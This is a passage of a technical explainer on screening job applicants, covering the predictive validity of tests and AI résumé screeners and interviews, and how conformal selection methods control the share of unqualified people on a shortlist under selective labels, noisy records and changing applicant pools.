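- *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The average validity was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them, although the reviewers did correct the predictive studies for range restriction.
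- Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, found that using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools leads to overestimates. This counts against the remedy that Oh and colleagues propose, though they do adjust the norms.
- Fine (2025) compared the same assessment in existing and applicant groups without range restriction among the applicants, and found no significant difference in validity. The samples were large, at 2,942 and 2,880 people, but they were consumers at two financial institutions rather than employees and job applicants.

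The dispute over the estimate for cognitive ability matters less for a strict target than for a looser one. If half of all applicants are qualified, about 16% of those in the top 10% would be unqualified even under the old estimate of 0.51, which is too many for a strict target. Selecting the top 10% would meet a target of 0.2 under the old estimate but not under the new one.

### Machine scores of résumés

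The validity estimates above cover traditional methods, and there is much less evidence on how well machine scores predict job performance. Most studies of AI résumé screeners test for bias, as *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) notes. Others test whether a model can recognise the better résumé, which is easier to check than whether the applicant who wrote it would do the job better.

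*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave language models pairs of artificial résumés that differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. The models did not always pick the more qualified candidate, and they did worst when the résumés were similar. This is a problem for shortlisting because the cut-off often falls among applicants with similar résumés.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed the presentation of résumés but not the candidates' competence. It tested small open models, which are well behind the current best. The strongest, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.781 on the benchmark's own measure of validity, which is not comparable with the correlations above. Models that scored well on validity were not necessarily stable when the presentation changed. Two simple keyword methods changed their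 decisions in 4% and 5% of cases, much less often than the language models, but the benchmark includes them as a reference for stability, not as good screeners.

Résumés can be wrong, so even a perfect reader of them could misjudge applicants. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied applicants for a junior software job who had completed an interview with an AI system. About 21% had listed at least one required skill in which they showed no proficiency in the interview. An independent expert reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96% of the system's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a skill.

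There is some evidence that algorithms can still beat human screeners who see the same information. Aka and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill in which a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did. They also cite research by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in which managers who overrode job test scores hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have chosen.

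### Field experiments with AI interviews

AI interviews give the employer new information about applicants, so they could raise validity above what a résumé allows. Aka and colleagues tested this in two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, which developed the interview system. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score, or to recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people for an interview with a hiring manager, who did not know which group a candidate came from, and 108 attended. If the other 32 count as failures, 46% of the candidates shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The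 difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for one junior job to a pipeline with or without the AI interview. Each pipeline produced a shortlist of 35. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher with the interview, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 15% of cases.

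If "qualified" means passing the final interview, the first experiment lowered the FDP substantially, from about 71% to 54%, but more than half of the candidates on the new shortlist still failed or did not turn up.

Aka and colleagues also trained models on half of a historical sample of 4,372 candidates and tested them on the other half. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a candidate who passes the final interview scores higher than one who fails. For junior candidates, adding the AI interview raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79. Under the normal model, these figures correspond to validities of roughly 0.27 and 0.6 if half of the candidates pass. For more senior candidates, whose résumés contain more information, the AUC rose only from 0.78 to 0.86.

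These validities are for predicting another interview, not job performance. Aka and colleagues had no data on retention or productivity. Zhao and Wei (2026) warn in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, their review of AI recruitment, that better predictions on a company's private records do not prove better hiring or job performance.

Avery and colleagues followed applicants for longer. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored 1,019 recorded interviews, and another tool scored the CVs. The researchers then checked LinkedIn a year later to see who had found a new job or role:

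| Score | People with LinkedIn data | Increase in the chance of a new job or role per standard deviation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview score | 799 | 7.2 points | 2.0% |
| Recruiters' interview score | 835 | 3.9 points | 0.6% |
| CV score | 2,437 | 4.3 points | 0.7% |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI score predicts success substantially better than the recruiters do. It had the strongest relationship with all three outcomes they examined, which were a new job or role, seniority, and moving from unemployment into work. But for a new job or role, its advantage over the recruiters' scores was only marginally significant, and all three scores were weak predictors. Explaining 2% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Yes-or-no outcomes lower correlations somewhat, but the figure stays below 0.2 even after adjusting for that. At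 a validity of 0.2 and a base rate of 50%, 36% of the top-scoring 10% would be unqualified.

The scores may look worse than they are because the outcome is whether someone finds a new job within a year. That depends on the labour market and on whether the person keeps looking, and someone who stays in a good job counts as a failure.

The largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), compared interviews by AI voice agents with interviews by human recruiters and measured what happened after hiring. It covered 70,000 applicants, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, based on the interview and a standardised test. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%.

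Since the last two numbers rose by almost the same proportion, new hires were about as likely as before to stay for 30 days. The firm hired more people without a visible loss of quality, and Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity. This resembles higher power at a similar FDP. But people still judged the results, so the experiment tested a better way of collecting information rather than a machine score.

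AI interviews also shrink the pool, because some applicants, including qualified ones, leave before they can be scored. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, about 75% of the invited applicants did not complete the interview. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, requiring a recorded interview roughly halved the share of applicants who continued, including among the most qualified.

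### Adding more tests

An employer that needs to meet a strict target can combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the best weighting of six common ones, including structured interviews, biographical data and cognitive ability tests, has a validity of 0.61. According to the Taylor-Russell tables, if half of applicants are qualified and the employer selects the top 10% using a score with a validity of 0.60, 10% of those selected will be unqualified. But structured interviews are a large part of that combination, so the employer would have to interview every applicant, which screening is meant to avoid.

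Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, model this trade-off between accuracy and cost. In a simple case, half of the candidates are skilled and each test gives the wrong answer one time in three. The errors are independent, and the employer hires only people who pass every test:

| Tests per candidate | Unskilled share of those hired | Skilled candidates hired | Tests per hire |
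|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | 7 |
| 3 | 11% | 30% | 18 |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 38 |

Each extra test lowers the unskilled share but also rejects more skilled people and raises the cost. Stopping as soon as a candidate fails a test would reduce the number of tests per hire under the three-test rule from 18 to about 11. Cohen and colleagues show that an employer can do better by deciding after each result whether to test again. A candidate who has passed two tests out of three is more likely to be skilled than a new one, so a fourth test is a better use of money than testing someone new. These gains depend on the tests' errors being independent. Two models that read the same CV are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so a second model's score adds less than a different kind of test.

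## Whether the recorded outcome measures qualification

The cap on the FDR depends on the employer's records of who was qualified, which may not show who could do the job. In their hiring test, Jin and Candès treat a job offer as "a perfect proxy" for being qualified. A target of 0.1 then means that, on average, at most 10% of the shortlist would not have received an offer.

### What each outcome measures

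An employer could use any of these outcomes to define "qualified":

| Recorded outcome | What it measures | When the employer knows it | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a recruiter's review | A recruiter's opinion of the application | Within days | Everyone whose application a recruiter read |
| Received an offer | The interviewers' opinion, and the number of vacancies | Within weeks | People who had an interview |
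| Started work | The same, plus the candidate's wish to take the job | Within months | People who had an interview |
| Good rating after a year | A manager's opinion of the person's work | After a year | Hires who stayed long enough for a review |
| Stayed for a year | Performance, but also pay, working conditions and other job offers | After a year | All hires |

If an employer interviews eight good candidates for five vacancies, three of them are recorded as failures. Someone who turns the job down for a better one also counts as a failure if the recorded outcome is "started work". Zhao and Wei distinguish qualification (evidence that a person meets the criteria for the job) from preference (the willingness of either side). They warn that data on what recruiters and candidates did mix the two, and also depend on whether a recruiter saw the application.

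Ratings come closer to job performance, but people disagree about what good performance is. *Artificial or intelligent?*, which discusses selection for medicine, calls the lack of agreement on what makes a good doctor "the criterion problem". Without an agreed standard, researchers have often used supervisors' ratings.

The later outcomes also cover far fewer people. The firm in *Hiring as Exploration* received 48,719 applications in 2016 and 2017. It interviewed 2,617 of those applicants, and only 296 had a performance rating. An employer that mainly wants to save its interviewers' time could reasonably define "qualified" as "would pass our interview", which it can observe quickly and for more people, but the shortlist will then reproduce the interviewers' mistakes.

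### How a valid shortlist can repeat an old practice

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, of whom 800 have a relevant degree and 200 are self-taught. In each group 10% are qualified, which makes 80 graduates and 20 self-taught applicants. The recruiters passed the 80 qualified graduates and rejected everyone else, including the 20 qualified self-taught applicants. The employer uses "passed the recruiters' review" as its outcome.

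If the developer trained the model on earlier decisions by the same recruiters, the model will give self-taught applicants very low scores. Suppose the next 1,000 applicants are just like the last 1,000. With q at 0.1, conformal selection might return a shortlist of 60 graduates, 54 of them qualified. The FDP is 10%, which meets the cap. This figure also holds for true qualification, because the recruiters judged graduates accurately. But the shortlist omits all 20 qualified self-taught applicants, and the cap does not account for them because it applies only to people on the shortlist.

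A fairer score would help only partly. Suppose the employer replaces the model with a skills test on which qualified graduates and qualified self-taught people do equally well, but keeps the old records. At one cut-off, 98 past applicants passed: 72 qualified graduates, 18 qualified self-taught people and 8 unqualified people. About as many new applicants pass. With correct outcomes, the estimated FDP would be (1 + 8) ÷ 98, or 9%, and the employer could use this cut-off. But in the old records the 18 self-taught people count as unqualified, so the estimate is (1 + 8 + 18) ÷ 98, or 28%. The employer has to raise the cut-off, which excludes qualified people from both groups.

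Developers often use recruiters' decisions as the outcome their models predict. According to *Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, some train models to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview. Others predict who gets hired, but count everyone who never had an interview as a failure. Both approaches provide an outcome for every applicant, but neither distinguishes the recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision. The paper cites research in which such models tended to be more biased against racial minorities.

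### Outcomes that exist only for the people hired

Using performance ratings avoids this confusion, but an employer has ratings only for the people it hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this situation, using bail decisions as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy among them may not carry over to the rest.

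*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the process as a repeating sequence and lists job admissions among its examples. In hiring it would run as follows:

1. The employer sees every application.
2. It scores the applications with its current model.
3. It accepts the applicants whose scores reach a threshold.
4. It observes outcomes only for the people it accepted.
5. It updates the model and starts again with new applicants.

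If the employer learns only from the applicants it accepts, each model determines which data are available for the next one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in evaluation, where the data come from the decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

Selective labels can break the guarantee even if the applicant pool never changes. Jin and Candès mention that last year's documented candidates may be more competent than average. Suppose 1,000 people apply each year, 100 of them qualified, and the employer has calibration data on 500 past hires, of whom 460 got a satisfactory review. Only 8% of these hires count as unqualified, which is below a target of 10%, so the clipped method shortlists all 1,000 applicants. The employer expects at most 10% of them to be unqualified, but 90% are.

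The variant cfBH0, which compares new applicants only with unqualified past ones, would avoid this mistake. But it would have only 40 past applicants to compare with, so any non-empty shortlist would need at least 244 applicants. Since the pool has only 100 qualified people, at least 59% of such a shortlist would be unqualified.

### Recorded features and unrecorded impressions

Whether an employer can correct for selective labels depends on what its recruiters went by.

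Suppose the employer based past hiring decisions only on the application, hiring 80% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates, chosen at random within each group. The calibration data would contain too many graduates, but the hired graduates would perform like graduates in general. The employer could restore the original mix by counting each hired graduate as 1.25 people and each hired non-graduate as five. Jin and Candès developed their weighted p-values for cases like this, where past decisions favoured applicants with certain known features.

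Unrecorded impressions are harder to correct for. Suppose 100 people send in practically identical applications, and 50 of them would do well in the job. A recruiter phones them all and hires the 20 who sound best, of whom 16 do well. The employer keeps no notes of the calls, so in its data 80% of people with this application succeed, when the true figure is 50%. Weighting the data can't fix this, because the 20 hires have the same application and therefore get the same weight, which leaves the success rate at 80%.

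Without further assumptions, the employer can only work out a range. If none of the 80 rejected people would have done well, the success rate for this application is 16%, and if all of them would have, it is 96%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports results of the same type for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. If the human sees more than the algorithm does, the data narrow the answer only to a range. An exact answer requires two conditions:

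- Among people with the same recorded features, selection has nothing to do with the outcome.
- People with every combination of features have a real chance of selection.

If recruiters never hire self-taught applicants, those applicants have no real chance of being hired, so the requirement fails and the data contain no self-taught hires to count more heavily. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when experts use only recorded information. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to infer some of the missing outcomes. That would be a bad idea for the employer whose recruiters rejected every self-taught applicant, because their decisions were consistent but wrong.

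### Learning about applicants the old rule excluded

An employer can also collect the missing outcomes by interviewing people it would normally reject. *Hiring as Exploration* tested a systematic way of choosing these people, using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters had interviewed about 5% of the applicants, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire. "Qualified" here means that the company would hire the person after an interview.

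Li, Raymond and Bergman compared two models. The standard one picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring one, called an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for people whose features are rare in the training data. After every 100 applicants, each model is updated with the results of the people it picked. The prediction for people with an unusual background goes up if similar applicants did well and down if they did badly. Either way, their background becomes less rare in the data and the bonus shrinks.

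Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had:

| Who chose | Share of interviews leading to a hire | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% |

The exploring model did about five percentage points worse than the standard model but still far better than the recruiters. As a shortlist, its selection would have an FDP of about 73%, far above a strict target.

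The hiring figures for the models are estimates because the recruiters had not interviewed most of the people the models picked. Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred the missing results from interviewed people with similar applications, which works only if the recruiters did not rely on unrecorded impressions. That is plausible, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that was not in the data. The economists could also test it, because applicants were assigned to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more people than one at the 25th. If recruiters had useful hunches, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

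Hiring outcomes are known for applicants who were interviewed, so a comparison limited to them doesn't require inferring outcomes. When the standard model and a model of recruiters' preferences disagreed about these applicants, the company had hired 17–20% of those the standard model favoured and 5–8% of those the model of recruiters' preferences favoured.

The study used old data, so the exploring model could learn only from the applicants it picked whom recruiters had actually interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five. To see how the models would adapt to a change, Li, Raymond and Bergman ran a simulation in which the success rate of Black applicants rose to 100% during 2018. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard one, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had few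 results to learn from.

Neither model can correct the mistakes of the company's interviewers. If interviewers unfairly reject a certain kind of applicant, exploration will only show that such applicants don't get hired. Among the few employees with performance data, higher model scores were mostly correlated with better ratings, though not all the correlations were statistically significant. The applicants recruiters preferred did, if anything, slightly worse on the job.

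### Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants

A simpler way to fill the gap is to interview a random sample of rejected applicants. Suppose an employer shortlists 100 of 1,000 applicants. Of the 100 applicants who are qualified, 50 are on the shortlist and 50 are among the rejected. The employer interviews a random 5% of the 900 rejected applicants, or 45 people, and counts each as 20 people.

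A lottery picks among rejected applicants without using anyone's impressions of them, and every applicant has a known chance of being picked. Weighting therefore works even for kinds of people the recruiters would never have chosen.

The 45 extra interviews would find only two or three qualified people on average, or one for every 18 interviews, compared with one for every two on the shortlist. A single round would also give only a rough estimate of how many qualified people the employer is missing. The estimate would average 50, with a standard error of about 30. Ten rounds would reduce the standard error to about 10, if the pool stays the same.

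The employer can sample a larger share of the applicants just below the cut-off, who are more likely to be qualified. For instance, it could conduct 44 interviews by sampling 15% of the 200 people closest to the cut-off and 2% of the other 700. Each person sampled from the 700 then represents 50 applicants, so one surprising result in that group changes the estimate a great deal.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent recruiters run a similar experiment by accident. If they sometimes pass people they would usually reject, the data include those people's outcomes, and a model trained on the data can correct the recruiters' bias. If their decisions are too consistent, the model will reproduce the bias or make it worse.

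Random interviews show only who passes an interview. To find out how rejected applicants would perform after a year, the employer would have to hire some of them at random, and in this example about 94% of those hires would be unqualified. A work sample test would be much cheaper than hiring them, but these tests predict job performance only moderately well. The interviewers shouldn't know which candidates came from the lottery, because they might mark those candidates down.

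### Errors in the recorded outcome

Even when an outcome is recorded for everyone, it can be wrong for some people. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 for supervisors' ratings. At that reliability, ratings would put about 22% of employees on the wrong side of the pass mark, if half of all employees are truly qualified and both ratings and true performance follow bell curves.

When the records class an unqualified person as qualified, that person is left out of the count of unqualified high scorers. This makes the p-values of new applicants too small, and the FDR can exceed q. When the records class a qualified person as unqualified, the p-values become too large and the shortlist gets shorter.

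*Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) showed both effects in a simulation with 1,000 calibration records and 100 new cases. The simulation added random errors to the recorded outcomes and ran the clipped method 500 times. When the errors raised the outcomes on average, the FDR rose well above the target. When the errors averaged zero, the FDR stayed below the target, but the method lost more than 20% of its power.

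Errors that average zero can still make high scorers look less qualified than they are, because most high scorers are qualified and so there are more qualified people to misclassify. Suppose 90 of 100 high scorers are qualified and the records are wrong about 10% of each group. Nine qualified people are then recorded as unqualified and one unqualified person as qualified. The group appears to contain 18 unqualified people instead of 10, so an employer with a 10% target will raise its cut-off unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues prove that the FDR stays below the target when the record is large and its errors are symmetric and unrelated to the applicant. The proof also requires that outcomes for each kind of applicant be spread symmetrically around a single peak, and that the target not be too high.

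By the same arithmetic, on a shortlist with nine qualified people for every unqualified one, the two kinds of error cancel out if the chance of wrongly passing an unqualified person is nine times the chance of wrongly failing a qualified one. Misclassification pushes the FDR above the 10% cap only if the ratio is higher than that. In one of the simulations by Yu and colleagues, the ratio was four, and the clipped method still lost power.

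### How the correction works

Robust Conformalized Selection (RCS), the method that Yu and colleagues propose, gives a weight to every past applicant whom the records class as unqualified:

w(x) = P(unqualified, given application x) ÷ P(recorded as unqualified, given application x)

Suppose people with a certain application are qualified 80% of the time, and the employer wrongly fails one qualified person in ten but never passes an unqualified one. The employer will record 28% of these people as unqualified: the 20% who are, plus the 8% who were wrongly failed. Each recorded failure therefore gets a weight of 20 ÷ 28, so seven count as five.

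RCS then estimates the FDP at each cut-off:

estimated FDP = (m ÷ n) × (total weight of recorded failures above the cut-off) ÷ (new applicants above the cut-off)

The procedure uses the lowest cut-off at which the estimated FDP is at most q. If every recorded outcome has the same probability of being flipped at random, the employer can raise the limit instead of using the weights. For example, if 10% of outcomes are flipped, a group with a true FDP of 10% has an apparent FDP of 18%, so an employer whose limit is 10% can accept an apparent FDP of up to 18%.

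Yu and colleagues prove that RCS controls the FDR as the numbers of past and new cases grow, but unlike ordinary conformal selection, it has no exact guarantee for a limited number of records. They tested it on Californian census data, using 10,000 people for calibration and 10,000 as new cases, to find people who earned more than $50,000 a year. They flipped some income labels at random, as an agency might do to protect privacy. With RCS, the FDR stayed close to every target from 0.05 to 0.20, and power was much higher than with the clipped method.

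In that test, Yu and colleagues knew the error rate because they had set it. An employer would have to estimate how often its records mark qualified people as unqualified and unqualified people as qualified, from cases where it knows both the recorded and the true outcome. One of the simulations used 500 such cases. In hiring, that could mean reassessing 500 past applicants or employees much more carefully. A cautious estimate of the error rate can be enough. In simulations of a related task, RCS stayed below the target when it used a lower limit for the error rate, though it lost some power.

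### Why a biased recruiter is not random noise

Random errors partly cancel out when a developer trains a model on many records, but a recruiter's bias does not, because it always affects the same people in the same direction. The model learns that bias as if it were a genuine pattern.

The simplest version of RCS assumes that all qualified people face the same risk of a wrong rejection. In the example with self-taught applicants, the recruiters wrongly rejected 20 of 100 qualified people, but the rate was 0% for graduates and 100% for self-taught people. If the employer applies the overall rate of 20% to everyone, it will accept a shortlist with an apparent FDP of up to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. With the model trained on the old decisions, that shortlist consists only of graduates, whose records are correct, so its true FDP could also be as high as 28%, well above the employer's 10% target.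 The cap would have held without the correction, and the self-taught applicants are missing from the shortlist either way.

RCS also has a version in which the error rates depend on the application. Let r be the share of people with a given application whom the records class as unqualified. Let a be that share among those who really are unqualified, and b the share among those who are qualified. The weight is then

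w = (r − b) ÷ ((a − b) × r)

The recruiters rejected every self-taught applicant, so r, a and b are all 1 for this group and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The employer therefore needs evidence from outside its records, such as interviews with randomly chosen applicants from the group.

The employer's records can't show that the recruiters were biased, either, because they would look the same if none of the 200 self-taught applicants had been qualified. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about medical data, where observation alone cannot settle whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels.

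## When new applicants differ from past ones

An employer that uses last year's records to screen this year's applicants assumes that the two groups are alike. If they aren't, the shortlist can contain far more unqualified people than the target allows, and the calculation won't show it.

### What has to stay the same

Jin and Candès consider it reasonable to assume that new applicants resemble past ones if the applicant pool is stable over the years. In practice, that requires at least the same job, advertising, labour market and way of applying. Adding customer calls to a technical job changes who can do it well. A new job board or a higher advertised salary attracts different people. Layoffs at a competitor bring in experienced applicants who were not looking for a job a year earlier, and a one-click form attracts people who would not have filled in a long one.

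Some of these changes are covariate shift, where the mix of applicants changes but people with the same application are as likely to be qualified as before. Others are concept shift, where that likelihood changes. The new job board may cause only covariate shift, while the customer calls cause concept shift. An employer can detect and correct for covariate shift from the new applications alone, but it can't detect concept shift until it learns whether some of the new applicants are qualified.

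Even if the applicant pool stays the same, past data can be unrepresentative when outcomes are recorded only for some candidates (selective labels). Jin and Candès warn that these candidates may be more competent than average.

### When qualified people are rarer than in the record

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 people in an employer's record were qualified, but only 200 of 1,000 new applicants are. Qualified and unqualified people score just as they did before. At some cut-off, the score lets through 15% of unqualified people and 95% of qualified ones:

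| | Past applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people in the group | 200 | 800 |
| Unqualified people above the cut-off | 30 | 120 |
| Qualified people above the cut-off | 760 | 190 |

With q at 0.1, the clipped method estimates an FDP of (1 + 30) ÷ 310, or 10%, and accepts this cut-off. The true FDP is 120 ÷ 310, or 39%. The estimate is about four times too low because the record understates how common unqualified people are by a factor of four.

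Choi proves that this is nearly as bad as it gets when only the share of qualified people changes. If p is the unqualified share of the population behind the record and r that of the new pool, the FDR in large samples is at most

r × (q ÷ p), or r if q is larger than p

which is 40% here. The bound is sharp, in that some scores come as close to it as one likes. Choi also shows that the cap still holds if unqualified people are at least as common in the record as in the new pool. A pool that has improved therefore costs the employer some power but does not break the guarantee.

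This is concept shift by the definitions above, because an applicant with a given score is now less likely to be qualified. It is an unusually mild kind, because the variant cfBH0 still works under it. In the example, cfBH0 gives the applicants at the cut-off a p-value of at least 31 ÷ 201, or about 15%, and rejects these applicants. But cfBH0 works only if unqualified people score as they used to, and AI-written applications make that doubtful.

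### Weighting the past applicants

For covariate shift, Jin and Candès developed Weighted Conformalized Selection (WCS). It gives every application x a weight:

w(x) = share of such applications in the new pool ÷ share of such applications in the record

The method assumes that this one number accounts for the whole difference between the groups. Formally, if P is the distribution of applications and outcomes in the record and Q the distribution in the new pool, then

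dQ/dP(x, y) = w(x)

Two people with the same application get the same weight, whether or not they turned out to be qualified, because the outcome y does not appear on the right-hand side.

For example, an employer might have records of 200 past applicants, including 20 career changers, and 200 new applicants, including 80 career changers. The share of career changers rose from 10% to 40%, so each past career changer gets a weight of 4. The share of everyone else fell from 90% to 60%, so each of the other past applicants gets a weight of about 0.67. The weights still add up to 200, the number of past applicants.

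Suppose 30% of each group reaches a certain cut-off, but the score is worse at judging career changers:

| | Past applicants above the cut-off | Unqualified among them | New applicants above the cut-off | Unqualified among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career changers | 6 | 2 | 24 | 8 |
| Others | 54 | 3 | 36 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 5 | 60 | 10 |

Without weights, a new applicant at the cut-off has a p-value of (1 + 5) ÷ 201, or 3.0%. The limit for 60 people with q at 0.1 is also 3.0%, so all 60 make the shortlist, and 17% of them are unqualified. The weighted p-value, with the clipped V, is

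p = (own weight + total weight of unqualified past applicants who scored higher) ÷ (own weight + total weight of all past applicants)

The five unqualified people above the cut-off now have a total weight of 2 × 4 + 3 × 0.67, or about 10. A new applicant at the cut-off gets a p-value of 5.3%, or 6.9% if she is a career changer. Both p-values are over the limit, so the employer has to raise the cut-off.

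Uneven weights make a set of records less informative. A common way to measure the remaining information is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 200² ÷ (20 × 4² + 180 × 0.67²), or about 100, so the 200 records carry about as much information as 100 unweighted ones. The figure is only a rough guide. *Beyond Validity* (2026), which studies the limits of the same weighted p-values in detecting anomalies, points out that two sets of records with the same effective size can have their heaviest weights at different scores and so provide different evidence.

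The loss falls mainly on career changers. A career changer who outscores everyone in the record has a p-value of 4 ÷ 204, or 2.0%, because the calculation includes her own weight of 4. She can make the shortlist only if it has at least 40 people. An applicant with the same score who is not changing careers has a p-value of 0.33% and needs a shortlist of at least seven.

### Why the usual procedure no longer has a proof

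Each weighted p-value is still valid on its own. But applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all of them creates a problem for the employer, because the proof for unweighted p-values relies on those p-values rising and falling together.

Weights can reverse this. Imagine a record of 100 people in which career changers weigh 4 and others weigh 1. Five unqualified non-changers scored above 0.8, and a few unqualified career changers scored 0.7. Two new applicants, both non-changers, score 0.8 and 0.6. Their p-values depend on how many career changers happen to be in the record:

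| Career changers in the record | p-value at 0.8 | p-value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 25.2% |

More career changers in the record add weight to the denominator for both applicants, but to the numerator only for the one who scored 0.6, so that applicant's p-value rises while the other's falls. This can't happen without weights, because the denominator is always n + 1. Jin and Candès found that positive dependence is likely to fail when the people in the record with the largest weights have low values of V. In hiring, these are unqualified people with high scores.

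Whether the failure does any damage was an open question until recently. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the FDR below the target in all the experiments by Jin and Candès, who also proved that it does so as the record grows. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, settled the matter with a counterexample: with 80 past cases, 8 new ones and a target of 10%, the FDR is 11.4%. That example needs one kind of case to weigh 137 times as much as another. In a search over hundreds of deliberately awkward cases, the FDR never exceeded 1.52 times the target. Lim also proves that the excess is small when

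(largest weight ÷ smallest weight) × m ÷ (n × q)

is small, where n is the number of past applicants and m the number of new ones. An employer with a long record and mild weights therefore risks little by using the ordinary procedure, but only WCS has an exact guarantee.

### How WCS restores the cap

WCS sets a separate limit for each new applicant. For applicant j it goes as follows:

1. Add j to the record as if she were an unqualified past applicant, with her own weight.
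2. Compute a p-value for every other new applicant against this enlarged record. Jin and Candès call these auxiliary p-values. Each is the weight of the unqualified people in the enlarged record who scored higher, divided by its total weight.
3. Set j's own p-value to zero, run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the whole pool, and note the length R_j of the resulting shortlist.
4. Keep j if her real weighted p-value is at most q × R_j ÷ m.

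After doing this for everyone, the employer prunes the list by finding the largest number r such that at least r of the people kept have an R_j of r or less. It shortlists only the people whose R_j is r or less. If four people are kept with R_j values of 3, 3, 3 and 5, then r is 3, and the employer drops the fourth person because her limit assumed a shortlist of five.

The first three steps keep an applicant's luck from affecting the length of the shortlist. The record and applicant j together form one unordered group of people. If j is unqualified, the auxiliary p-values depend on who is in the group but not on which member is j. Given the group, R_j is therefore fixed, and each member is j with probability proportional to that member's weight. The chance that an unqualified j stays within her limit is then at most q × R_j ÷ m. Pruning ensures that the final shortlist has at least R_j people,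 so each error makes up at most 1 ÷ R_j of it. Each applicant again contributes at most q ÷ m to the FDR, so the total is at most q.

This plain form of pruning usually selects too few people. Jin and Candès also offer versions that first multiply each R_j by a random number between 0 and 1, which keeps more people on the list but lets chance decide some cases. They tested all versions on the HIV compounds, after making promising compounds more likely to enter the calibration data, as a laboratory's preferences might. Because they created this shift themselves, they knew the weights exactly. Over 200 runs, the FDR stayed at or below targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, apart from random fluctuation.

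### When the employer has to estimate the weights

An employer can estimate weights by training a model to distinguish applications in the record from new ones. If the model is trained on equal numbers of both and puts the odds that an application is new at 3 to 1, that application's weight is 3. The employer has to train the model on applications that it then leaves out of both the record and the pool it screens.

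Jin and Candès prove that WCS then keeps the FDR at or below roughly q × γ², where γ is the largest factor by which any weight is wrong. (If γ is random, the bound uses its average effect.) With q at 0.1, the bound is about 14% if the weights are within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, and about 22% if they are within a factor of 1.5. An employer can easily make errors of this size. If it estimates the share of career changers from 100 past applications and finds 7 instead of the expected 10, their weight will be too large by a factor of 1.4. The bound is then about 20%, although the real FDR may be much lower.

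Other selection methods have this difficulty too. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends a related method to covariate shift, but its guarantees are only asymptotic when the weights are estimated. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use conformal p-values and includes an extension to covariate shift, but its FDR control is also asymptotic and assumes a correctly specified model.

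### Applicants unlike anyone in the record

If the record has no career changers, their weight is 40% divided by zero, which is undefined. No weighting can help, because the employer has never seen how such people turn out. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for similar methods, also states that weights can correct a covariate shift only where the old and new groups overlap.

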